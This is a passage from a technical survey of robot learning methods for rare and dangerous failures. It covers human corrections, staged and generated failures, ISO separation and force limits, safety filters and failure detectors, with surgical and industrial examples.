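In HIL-SERL, a widely used example, a person watches the robot practice and takes over when needed. The program stores these corrections with the demonstrations and also in the general record of practice, and each training update draws on both. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, tested HIL-SERL on five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. It averaged 83.7% success with a human intervention rate of 54%. Their own system sends most requests for help to automatic routines,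 such as steering back to a successful demonstration, and reached 89.7% success with a human intervention rate of 0.8%. Someone still had to be available to stop the robot, so the supervisor's workload probably fell by less than those figures suggest.

RECAP is Physical Intelligence's method for improving a VLA from its own practice. As Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALOE*, RECAP trains a value model on the outcomes of recorded runs to predict how a run will turn out. It uses the model to judge which recorded actions improved the robot's prospects, and trains the policy to favor them. Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that the records mix old policies with human control, so the value model may underrate a new way to recover that the latest policy has learned. ALOE instead estimates what would happen if the current policy carried on, and uses the lowest of several estimates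 to avoid overrating unfamiliar actions. It had the highest success rate on all four test tasks, including phone assembly.

*ROVE* (2026) deals with poor human corrections. To take over a humanoid, an operator wearing a virtual reality headset first has to match the robot's pose. Even skilled operators then hesitate or pull the hands back before making progress. ROVE labels this adaptation period separately and ends it with the same penalty as a failed run, so that the value model doesn't learn to rate hesitation as recovery. It also trains the value model with more weight on runs that turned out better than predicted.

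Retraining the policy over three rounds of practice and correction raised its success rate from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard, and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied the corrections directly, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone. It had worked well elsewhere with simpler controls, such as a steering wheel, so the value of a correction seems to depend on how easily a person can take over.

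ROVE's optimistic value estimates would be risky in surgery. If most slips in the recordings ended in a good recovery, the value model could give a dangerous state a high score even though a few slips ended in injury. ALOE's more cautious method seems better suited to surgery, but neither study included failures that could hurt someone.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, found that the reliability of a correction also varies between joints. When people corrected an arm plugging in a phone charger, the spread of their corrections was about three times as large in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. BEE leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small second policy to adjust its actions. A separate model predicts the person's correction for each joint, âᵢ, and its standard deviation, σᵢ. Training then aims to keep

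(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

below a fixed limit, where aᵢ is the action for joint i and D is the number of values in the chunk. A joint with three times the spread therefore incurs one-ninth of the penalty for the same deviation, which leaves reinforcement learning more room to improve on the person.

The table shows success rates after 70 practice runs on each real task and 25 in simulation. RLT trains directly on human corrections, but DSRL cannot use them.

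| Task | VLA before practice | RLT | DSRL | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger* | 90.0% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 13.3% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth* | 36.7% | 73.3% | 31.7% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% | 91.2% |

*Scored only on the part of the task that needs precision.

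BEE's lead is large, but the small practice budget exaggerates it. With about three times as much practice, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger. BEE also needed a lot of supervision on some tasks, such as the cloth task, where people controlled the robot for 65% of the practice steps. Its perfect score on the charger comes from only 60 trials, and a robot that fails 2% or 3% of the time could easily succeed in all 60.

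### When a robot should ask for help

A fixed budget of requests ignores how serious a failure would be. Suppose a robot's chance of failing without help is p, a failure costs C, and interrupting a person costs c. If the person always prevents the failure, asking is worthwhile when pC > c, or

p > c / C.

The table uses the invented failure costs from earlier. An interruption costs $2 in the two industrial jobs (three minutes of a worker's time at $40 an hour) and $100 in surgery.

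| Job | Cost of a failure (C) | Cost of an interruption (c) | Ask when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a box | $5 | $2 | 40% |
| Fitting a part beside a worker | $2,000 | $2 | 0.1% |
| Clipping and cutting a duct | $1,000,000 | $100 | 0.01% |

A packing robot can attempt a task without asking its supervisor for help unless its risk of failure is high. The assembly robot should ask when the risk is one in 1,000, and few risk estimates are precise enough to identify a probability that small. To check an estimate of 0.1%, a team would need to count the failures in thousands of runs that the model rated at that risk. Ten failures in 10,000 such runs would still be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

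ThriftyDAgger's risk score was not designed for this. Hoque and colleagues say it only has to separate risky states from others. The score also discounts success that is further in the future. With a discount of 1% per step, a robot certain to succeed in 100 steps would have a risk score of 63%. The score can still be useful for ranking states, but comparing it with 0.1% would be meaningless.

An assembly policy that fails in 2% of runs has an average failure probability 20 times the threshold. Unless the robot can estimate its risk of failure well enough to identify the runs that are much safer than average, it should ask for help in every run. At $2 a run, that would use up half of the $4 benefit assumed earlier.

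The threshold also depends on the fraction of failures, r, that the supervisor can prevent. The condition becomes p > c/(rC), so a supervisor who prevents only half of the failures raises the assembly threshold to 0.2%. Corrections also have some value as training data, which is a reason to ask more often early on. Hoque and colleagues suggest a larger budget during training than in later use.

### What supervisors can't prevent

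If harm happens faster than a person can react, r is close to zero and asking the supervisor during the movement is useless. Kelly and colleagues note that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognize and respond to danger. Suppose a supervisor needs half a second to react. An arm moving at 250 mm per second, the speed limit for the lighter safety requirement mentioned earlier, would travel 125 mm in that time, which is far enough to trap a hand.

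In surgery, the policy could position the instrument, then stop and let the surgeon approve or correct the position before the blades close. This would provide corrections in states the policy reached by itself, as DAgger requires, without letting it make the irreversible cut. The surgeon could still misread the same anatomy.

The supervisor's attention is another limit. At a 99.9% success rate and one run a minute, a supervisor would see a failure about once every two eight-hour shifts and would find it hard to stay alert. The closest evidence comes from Hoque and colleagues, who had ten people each supervise three simulated robots. With HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. The average was 9.2 with ThriftyDAgger, even though participants played a memory game between the robots' requests for help. Participants also reported less frustration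 and mental load with ThriftyDAgger. Each session lasted only 350 steps, which is too short to measure fatigue.

When an operator takes over, the robot may jerk if the operator's controls don't match its position. ROVE pauses the policy while the operator aligns the controls, and filters the first commands to prevent sudden joint movements. Pausing is harmless in a whiteboard task, but it may not be safe if the robot is holding a bleeding vessel closed.

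### Whether robots in use produce enough useful failures

Paxton objects in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* that useful failures become rarer as a policy improves. This also applies to corrections. A policy that improves from 98% to 99.9% success goes from failing once in 50 runs to once in 1,000. HG-DAgger's last training round showed this effect on a small scale, producing fewer corrections because the policy had already learned to avoid most unsafe states. Paxton adds that correcting failures as they happen is an inefficient way to collect data, because a single incident is never enough to fully explore what went wrong.

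Suppose a team learns only from corrected failures, and the failure rate p falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of corrections (the β = 1/2 assumed earlier). Halving p then takes four times as many corrections, and each failure takes up to twice as many runs to find. The total number of runs therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/p³, so halving p takes about eight times as many runs. If reaching a 98% success rate took 1,000 runs, reaching 99.9% would take about 8 million, which is 15 years of work for one robot doing a run a minute around the clock.

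A robot doesn't have to fail to produce useful data. Supervisors often step in before a failure, and Karli and Fitzgerald's result suggests that recordings from uncertain states are worth much more than the same number of ordinary demonstrations. Robots can also learn from successful runs through reinforcement learning, and developers can stage failures deliberately. However, the policies in these studies mostly started with success rates below 60%, when mistakes are common. None of the studies shows corrections raising a policy's success rate from 98% to 99.9%.

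A large fleet is a stronger reply, which Paxton partly accepts. He expects the growing number of robots to solve the problem eventually, if the robots do varied work and their owners share the data. In the calculation above, 1,000 robots would need less than six days. He also thinks homes could supply enough new situations, because companies can operate a home robot remotely when it gets stuck. For a tightly controlled assembly task, he suggests collecting enough data before installing the robot, so it doesn't need to learn on the job.

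Even a large fleet would not make this approach acceptable in surgery. The policy in the calculation would fail about 12,000 times before reaching 99.9%. In a warehouse, most of those failures would have minor consequences. But if each were an attempt to cut the wrong duct, and supervising surgeons missed one in ten, the policy would injure about 1,200 patients.

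## Getting data on rare and dangerous events

Live takeovers mostly correct common mistakes, because supervisors seldom see the rare ones. If an event happens once in 10,000 runs, recording 100 examples takes about a million runs, or nearly two years for one robot doing a run a minute around the clock. Even after 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that the event hasn't happened, and a team would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

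Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *ImitateCholec*). If an event occurs once in 10,000 of these operations, a developer who recorded every operation would still need about 16 months to collect 100 examples, and if the event were an injury, each example would involve an injured patient.

When harm is irreversible, a policy mainly needs to learn from the moments before it. A useful recording shows a surgical clip applier moving toward the wrong place and then backing away. Developers can make such recordings without hurting anyone.

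### Staging failures on purpose

The most direct method is to deliberately put the robot in a bad position and record a person getting it out. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a policy to clip and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders outside the body.

Hansen and colleagues recorded their training data on 34 gallbladders. The data contains 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, divided among 17 steps such as grasping the gallbladder, placing a clip and making a cut. A recovery starts with an instrument out of place, as after a missed grasp, and shows how to correct its position and finish the step. To reuse the tissue, the team used clips that did not latch and stopped the scissors before they closed, then added the closing motion to the recorded data. Only the last demonstrations placed a working clip or cut the tissue.

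*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes SRT-H, which splits the work between two policies. Every three seconds, a planner takes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the surgical site. It outputs both the next step and a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", along with a correction flag. The second policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the next step if it is off, and turns that instruction into about two seconds of movement. In training, the flag was on for recoveries and off for ordinary demonstrations, which helped the policy learn when to use each behavior.

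The planner chose the right step 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time and picked the right one of 18 correction types 70% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, 95% accuracy means about one wrong flag a minute. That may be tolerable while mistakes can be reversed, since the planner makes a new decision three seconds later, but not when the scissors are about to close.

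The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. People intervened only to load clips and change tools. A video on the project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier targeting both tubes before the planner redirects it to one. Eight successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. The test covered only clipping and cutting, on tissue that did not bleed or move with breathing. In a separate comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

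The researchers also tested versions without corrective instructions, without the wrist cameras, without the planner's extra training on live corrections, and without the split into two policies. They compared success, speed and recovery, and concluded that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering. They did not test a version that replaced the staged failures with the same number of ordinary demonstrations, which would have measured how much staging the failures helped.

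People can stage only the failures they think of. One person recorded 95% of the recoveries in ImitateCholec, so they mostly reflect that person's choice of what to practice. ImitateCholec also excluded about 10% of the gallbladders because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, and kept only those with two separable tubes. The recoveries could teach the robot to correct a badly placed instrument, but they offered little practice with confusing anatomy, the main cause of bile duct injuries.

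### Repairing the policy's own failures

Developers don't have to guess what will go wrong if they let the policy fail by itself in a simulator. Zhang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, uses AI models to find and repair those failures:

1. The policy attempts a set of simulated tasks, and the program saves the failed runs.
2. A model reviews each failed run and looks for the earliest moment when a useful correction was still possible.
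3. The simulator returns to that moment, and an AI agent takes control and fixes the immediate problem, for example by grasping an object the robot had missed.
4. The original policy takes over again. If it makes no lasting progress, the simulator returns to the handover point and the agent demonstrates a little more.
5. Another model grades every action the agent took. Only unbroken stretches of good actions enter the training data.

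In the main study, the VLA π0 failed in 67 of 300 training scenes. The procedure produced 27 usable repairs, and just over half of their actions passed the grading. The passing actions made up about 4% of the examples in the next round of training. The retrained policy succeeded in 88 of 100 other scenes, compared with 78 for a policy that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations alone.

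The recovery data fixed 18 failures but turned eight successes into failures. If the data had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. In an earlier study with a simpler policy that moved cans, 26 repairs raised successes from 102 to 112 out of 130, fixing 16 failures but losing six successes. The net gain in both studies is encouraging, but each used a single training run.

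The lost successes would be a serious concern in a dangerous job. A policy retrained on hazards may no longer do everything it did before, so the team has to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

Both studies took place entirely in simulation. If simulated tissue tears differently from real tissue, the robot could learn from the recoveries to pull too hard.

### Generating failures with world models

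A world model is a network that learns from recordings to predict what the cameras will show after the robot acts. Developers can use one to generate examples of failures without building a simulator by hand.

*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) generates realistic videos of how successful demonstrations could have failed. Visual and physical checks removed 41.9% of the results, leaving more than 120,000 pairs of a failure and its correction. Training on these pairs raised a model's accuracy at proposing corrections from 19.7% to 81.3%, and trials on a real robot confirmed that the corrections could work. The high rejection rate shows that the generated physics or images were often wrong, and the automatic checks probably missed some errors.

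*XPACE* (2026) keeps the generated part of each clip short. The clip starts with real video, switches to generated images in which the robot drifts off course and returns, and ends with real video of the expert finishing the task. A filter removes clips with too little drift, an incomplete return or a visible jump. The recoveries make up 8% of the training mix.

Short clips make sense because errors build up in generated video. In *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*, Govind, Reilly and colleagues (2026) generated recordings of old tasks to stop a robot from forgetting them. This reduced forgetting by up to 50%, but over long sequences the images deteriorated, and the actions did not always match the images.

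A world model makes a more dangerous error when it shows a failure as a success. *WoVR* (2026) gives an example in which the model generated a successful grasp but the real robot missed. Reinforcement learning on such videos rewards the policy for exploiting the model's mistakes. The problem can get worse during training, because the policy starts to take actions that were rare in the world model's data. WoVR therefore keeps updating the world model as the policy changes.

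*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) corrects this bias toward predicting success by training world models on altered demonstrations, which the researchers ran to confirm that they failed. These worked better than the same amount of new failure data from the policy. The results also supported keeping successful versions of the same demonstrations in the training data. The corrected models were better at telling successes from failures, which a model that simply predicts failure more often might not be. The researchers have not yet shown that this improves robot control.

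Imperfect world models can still raise average performance. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), policies trained in a world model adapted with 500 recorded runs succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 58.8% for policies trained directly in the test simulator for about 2,500 runs. This is weaker evidence that world models help with rare hazards, where they have the least data and one false prediction could make a dangerous movement look safe.

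### Multiplying a few corrections

A team can also collect a few real corrections and adapt them to many new situations. *IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) did this for robots that misjudge where an object is.

A person first corrects the policy ten times. The program then moves the object, gives the policy a new false position for it and lets the policy run until it makes a mistake. Next, the program takes one of the ten human recoveries, shifts it to match the object's true position and replays it. If the robot completes the task, the program saves the recovery and discards the mistake before it. The table shows success rates over 50 simulated trials.

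| Training data | Nut on a peg | Two-part assembly | Coffee pod in a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Original plus 10 corrections | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| Same, with the corrections given half the weight | 50% | 16% | 6% |
| 1,000 generated full demonstrations | 64% | 16% | 18% |
| Original plus 1,000 generated corrections, no new mistakes | 86% | 52% | 42% |
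| Original plus 1,000 generated corrections, with new mistakes | 98% | 70% | 80% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the policy made new mistakes or the program reused the original ten, so variety in the mistakes mattered as well as variety in the object's position.

Generated corrections improve a policy less than the same number of human ones, but they take much less human time to produce. In the assembly task, 100 human corrections gave a success rate of 46%, compared with 24% for 100 generated ones. The 100 human corrections took 30 minutes to collect, while the ten used to produce the generated data took under four. Increasing the generated set to 5,000 raised success to 88%. A policy trained this way in simulation also grasped a real block in 9 of 10 trials, while the original policy never did.

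IntervenGen works with rigid objects and slow movements. Shifting a recovery to a new position makes sense for a peg, which keeps its shape wherever it is, but a duct stretches and moves when an instrument pulls on it. The simulated robots in the table also learned the object's true position as soon as they touched it. With rougher information, success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points on the two tasks tested.

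Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, reuse the reason for a correction rather than the movement. A person takes over five to eight times per task and describes the problem, such as a mug that should stay upright. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then writes a scoring rule of the form

cost = gate × (correction + λ × task).

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how badly a movement repeats the problem, the task term favors progress, and λ sets the balance between them. The VLA proposes several movements, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost.

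On real robots, average task progress was 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. Because the VLA doesn't change, a correction should have little effect on unrelated tasks. But the program can choose only from the movements the VLA proposes, so it can't help if all of them are dangerous.

### Adding noise while a person demonstrates

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) is an older method that collects examples of recovery without running an unfinished policy. During a demonstration, a computer adds small random errors to the person's commands. The robot keeps drifting slightly off course, and the recording captures the person bringing it back.

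The errors should resemble those the policy will make. The researchers train a first policy, compare its actions with the person's, and set the noise covariance, which describes the size and direction of the errors, to

Σ = average of (a − a\*)(a − a\*)ᵀ,

where a is the policy's action and a\* is the person's. They then scale the noise to match the error they expect from the final policy.

Four people used DART, which adds noise to the demonstrator's actions, to teach a robot to push clutter aside and reach a mustard bottle. The robot succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% when it was trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations. With more noise, it succeeded 72% of the time, possibly because the noise made the robot too hard to control. On a simulated humanoid, the noise lowered the demonstrator's score by only 5% during data collection, whereas DAgger ran policies that scored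 over 80% lower than the demonstrator. Noise not tuned to the policy's errors led to unsafe policies.

DART's theory assumes that the noise doesn't affect the demonstrator's decisions, which may be false for people. *Disturbance-Injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (2022) also considers DART's assumption about the demonstrator's performance a key limitation. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) notes that DART assumes a single best action in each situation, although a person can often go either way around an obstacle.

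For rare events, a bigger problem is that the small random errors DART adds mostly produce small deviations. A robot can learn from them how to straighten a tilted box, but they won't produce a torn box or an unusual duct. Adding errors to the movement of a surgeon's scissors during an operation would also be unsafe, so a surgical team would have to use DART on phantoms or ex vivo tissue.

### Keeping mistakes out of the training targets

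Like a recording of a takeover, a recording of a recovery can teach the policy the mistake that came before it. SRT-H's recoveries avoid this by starting after the mistake, and IntervenGen removes the earlier part of the run. Zhang never trains the policy to copy its own failed attempts.

Even the teacher's actions need checking, because a teacher may approach an object badly, back away and then grasp it correctly. Zhang's grading can reject the bad approach and keep the retreat, which was useful once the robot was in the wrong place. When a policy predicts chunks of actions, a chunk that starts with good actions can include bad ones later, so Zhang blocks the bad actions from both the model's input and the training targets.

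### When hazards are too common in the data

These methods can make hazards much more common in the training data than they are when the robot is in use. This can be worthwhile when failures have serious consequences, as the earlier rule for dividing demonstrations shows, but it can make the robot worse at ordinary work.

Repeating a few examples is a poor substitute for collecting new ones. In the IntervenGen table, giving ten corrections half the weight improved results on two tasks and slightly worsened them on the third. All three results were far below those for 1,000 varied corrections, because the policy had overfitted to the ten.

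Training on varied examples can also make a robot worse at the usual case. In another IntervenGen test, a nut's handle could be on either side, and the robot could not tell which before trying to grasp it. The original policy always succeeded when the handle was on the usual side and never when it was on the other. After training on generated corrections, it succeeded 92% of the time with the usual side and 88% with the other. If the handle was on the unusual side in fewer than about 8% of runs, the new policy would fail more often overall than the original. If that happened once in 1,000 runs, the new policy would be worthwhile only if failing on the unusual side was at least 90 times as bad as failing on the usual one. Each success rate comes from 50 trials, so the real trade-off could be better or worse.

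Oversampling can also make a robot hesitant. Suppose one box in 1,000 has a torn bottom that the camera can't see, and demonstrators who know about the tear always stop. If half the demonstrations use torn boxes, a policy that reproduces the proportions in its data will stop for about half of all boxes. The problem is smaller if the robot can detect the hazard, because it can learn to stop only when the hazard is present. SRT-H's flag and OOPSIERECOVER's gate similarly limit corrections to situations that seem to need them.

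Risk estimates need a separate adjustment. Suppose a model predicts the chance of a hazard, which occurs in a fraction p of real runs but a fraction q of the training examples. If the hazards and ordinary runs are otherwise representative, the correct odds are

real odds = predicted odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)].

If the hazard occurs once in 10,000 runs but makes up half of the training data, a prediction of 50% means a real risk of 0.01%. The assembly robot described earlier should ask for help when its risk exceeds 0.1%, which corresponds to an original prediction of about 91%. If the robot applied the 0.1% threshold to the unadjusted predictions, it would ask in almost every run.

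If hazards make up a fraction p of situations in real use but a larger fraction q of the training data, developers can correct for the difference during training by giving each hazard example a weight of p/q and each ordinary example a weight of (1 − p)/(1 − q). The model still learns from a wide range of hazards, but its predictions reflect how often they occur in use. The team can then account for the cost of a failure when it sets the threshold for stopping or asking for help.

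Both corrections require an estimate of p, the event's true rate. For an event that nobody has recorded, that estimate may be little more than a guess. If the true rate is ten times higher than the estimate, the robot will underestimate small risks by about a factor of ten. Staged hazards that look different from real ones cause a further error that reweighting cannot fix.

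## Setting safety margins while the robot runs

A team can't stage every hazard, and a policy may underestimate the risk of hazards that nobody has recorded. The robot therefore needs protection during each run that works even when the policy is wrong. The simplest kind limits how fast the robot moves, how hard it pushes and how close it gets to people. Safety filters correct individual actions, and failure detectors raise an alarm when a run seems to be going badly.

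### Limits on distance, speed and force

The protective separation distance is the gap a robot must keep from a person so that it can stop before they touch. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h(T_r + T_s) is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and then brakes. The robot travels v_r T_r before it starts braking and S_s while braking. The term C allows for a hand reaching past the sensor before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

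Suppose a worker walks toward an arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed the formula assumes when the worker's speed isn't measured. The arm is moving at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. The worker covers 0.64 m in that time, and the arm moves 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking, so the distance is 0.89 m before sensing allowances. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses allowances totaling 0.12 m, which would raise the distance to 1.01 m.

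Slowing the robot shortens the distance. Hartmann and colleagues note that the reduced-speed function in ISO 10218 limits speed to 0.25 m/s. At that speed, with the same braking force, the arm in the example would need 0.31 m before allowances. A slow reaction lengthens the distance. If the robot relied on a policy that took in new images only every two seconds, the distance would grow from 0.89 m to 5.83 m. This is one reason to use a separate sensor and controller to detect people.

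The calculation uses the 2016 formula. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved the separation formulas into its Annex L and elaborated the method, so a company installing a robot should take the exact terms from the annex. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) lists the annex as normative, meaning mandatory. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s also appears in the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, a related standard on where to place protective devices, according to Motion and Mechatronics.

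A robot that fits parts beside a worker can't stay 0.89 m away, so it may have to rely on contact limits. The 2025 edition gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, and installers have to measure the forces and pressures during contact. The edition distinguishes a blow, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, which traps it.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that a limit on force becomes a limit on speed through the energy of the collision. If the body part acts like a spring of stiffness k, setting the energy of the impact equal to the energy stored in the spring gives

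v_max = F_max / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h.

F_max is the force limit, and m_r and m_h are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. With invented values of 150 newtons for the force limit, 50,000 newtons per meter for the stiffness, 10 kg for the arm and 1 kg for a hand, the speed limit is 0.70 m/s. If the hand is pinned against a bench, it can't recoil, which has the same effect as making m_h very large. The speed limit then falls to 0.21 m/s.

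None of these limits requires demonstrations. Engineers need measurements of how the robot stops at its highest speed and heaviest load, and a sensor that reliably detects people. The protection fails if the brakes wear, the arm picks up a heavier part than anyone tested, or a stack of boxes blocks the sensor's view of an approaching worker.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action from the policy and changes or blocks it if it would lead to an unsafe state. One common type uses a barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

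dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a constant chosen by the engineers. Suppose h is the spare distance between the robot and a worker, and γ is 2 per second. With 0.5 m to spare, the gap may shrink by up to 1 m/s. With 0.1 m to spare, it may shrink by only 0.2 m/s, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) builds such a filter from the separation rule. Its h is the closest the robot would come to the person if it started braking immediately, minus an allowance of 0.25 m. They compared the filter with a standard controller, which keeps the robot on its planned path and assumes the person is always approaching at 1.6 m/s. With their settings, the standard controller limits the robot to 1.41 m/s at a distance of 2 m and 0.57 m/s at 1 m, and stops it at 0.49 m.

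That caution slows the robot down. In a simulated run of about four hours, the standard controller averaged 15% of the planned speed and completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place path. A robot with the barrier filter completed 994 laps, but it swerved far from its path to avoid the person, and a swerving arm could hit something else. A second version, which slows down and stays inside a tube around the path, reduced the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real robot.

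The filter needs the person's position, speed and acceleration, which the team measured with a camera that tracks 18 points on the body and a radar sensor that double-checks the position. It also assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, and the 0.25 m allowance is meant to cover any error. The robot takes 0.55 seconds to react and stop from 1 m/s. If the person's acceleration toward the robot suddenly increased by 2 m/s², they would move 0.30 m farther than predicted in that time, which is more than the allowance. If the filter can't find a safe action, for instance after a sensor delay, it brakes as hard as possible.

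A filter can also cause problems for a learned policy by pushing the arm off course, into positions that may be missing from the policy's demonstrations. The team should therefore leave the filter on while collecting corrections, so that the training data cover the states the filter causes.

Reachability analysis identifies the states from which harm is unavoidable, whatever the robot does next. The filter has to act before the robot enters this set. The set is easy to find for an arm heading toward a fixed object. With the braking and reaction time that Parma and colleagues used, an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 0.35 m to stop, so a collision is unavoidable if the object is closer than that. But for a whole arm, there are usually too many combinations of positions and speeds to compute the set on a grid.

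Many systems instead work forward, checking everywhere the robot and the person could be in the next moment. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) says such methods can keep a robot working with a person only about 0.2 m away, provided sensors continuously measure the person's pose.

Both approaches need a quantity to measure, such as distance, but no simple formula gives how close a piece of tissue is to tearing. A latent safety filter learns such a measure from images. Its world model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. A classifier learns from labeled examples which latent states count as failures. Reinforcement learning in the world model then estimates which states lead to failure even if the robot takes its best available action.

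| Filter | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A formula for safety, a model of the robot's motion and live measurements | The measurements or the assumptions about people's movements are wrong |
| Reachability | A model of the motion and limits on what the robot and people can do | Something moves faster than the assumed limits, or there are too many states to check |
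| Latent filter | Recordings of varied actions, including labeled failures | The world model meets scenes or actions unlike its recordings |

The latent filter handles the widest range of harms, but it again depends on what its recordings cover. If they contain no torn tissue, it has no basis for predicting a tear, and a world model that wrongly predicts success, as in the earlier examples, would let a dangerous action through. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of checking robot policies and found a similar trade-off. Formal checks can offer guarantees, but only if their measurements and assumptions match reality. Checks based on a model's own signals need little computation but give less direct evidence of what the robot is doing.

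### Detecting failures

A filter blocks harms that someone has defined or labeled, while a failure detector can check for signs that a run is going wrong without a list of every possible failure.

Sentinel, which Agia describes in his thesis, combines two detectors. The first looks for erratic behavior. A policy usually predicts a new chunk of actions before the old one runs out, so the two predictions overlap. Sentinel samples many possible chunks at each prediction and measures how much the two sets differ where they overlap. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. This detector misses a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, so a vision-language model also checks the video for whether the task is progressing. The model took 14 seconds to respond on average, which is too slow to catch erratic behavior in time.

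On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all 10 failures and raised a false alarm in one of 10 successful runs. With so few failures tested, the true detection rate could still be about 75%. At one run a minute, a 10% false alarm rate would mean six false alarms an hour, which is above the earlier threshold of four visits an hour to a fenced cell.

On a simulated task with boxes of unusual sizes, Agia tested three detectors that raise an alarm when the camera images look unfamiliar. The policy could often handle boxes it had never seen, so these detectors raised an alarm in every successful run. The disagreement measure raised no alarm in 93% of those runs.

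In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a world model to detect failures in surgical tasks. The detector learns to predict what the camera should show from four recent images and the next four commanded actions. During a run, it scores how unlikely the actual image is under that prediction. They trained the detector only on successful demonstrations, 250 for each of two simulated tasks and 100 for each of two tasks on a da Vinci surgical robot. They then tested it on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones.

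The table compares its results with those of Sentinel and a detector that Huang and colleagues adapted from FAIL-Detect, an earlier method that also learns without examples of failure. The adapted detector scores how unusual the current observation is, without checking whether the last few actions explain it.

| Detector | Test | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
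| Sentinel | Pushing a chair | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s into the run |
| World model, wrist camera | Surgical tasks | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 s after the failure began |
| World model, fixed camera | Surgical tasks | 46.2% | 0% | – |
| Adapted FAIL-Detect, wrist camera | Surgical tasks | 61.9% | 2.5% | – |

The 95.6% is from the main version of the world model. Over four training runs with different random seeds, the detector caught an average of 93.4% of failures, with 4.7% false alarms. The researchers caused 230 of the failures on purpose, for example by opening the gripper or covering the image with simulated blood. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy made on its own, which are closer to what a hospital would see. The tissue was synthetic, and a surgical endoscope's view may be more like the fixed camera's than the wrist camera's. Detection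 was much worse with the fixed camera.

Timing is a bigger problem for surgery. On average, the alarm came about a second after the failure started. In that time, an instrument moving at 10 mm per second would travel about 10 mm, and a pair of scissors could close. The delay also varied with the type of failure: it was 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens, but 2.33 seconds when the robot was lowering a misaligned ring onto a post. Such a detector could stop a robot from continuing after it drops a needle, but it couldn't be relied on to prevent a wrong cut.

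SAFE tries to predict failure earlier by reading the internal activity of a VLA. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) explains that SAFE trains a small network to estimate, at each moment, whether the run will eventually fail. Unlike Sentinel and the surgical detector, SAFE needs failed runs for training. The paper's own method, also called SAFECAST, adds runs with deliberate changes, such as extra objects on the table or a reworded instruction, to both the training data and the runs used to set the alarm threshold.

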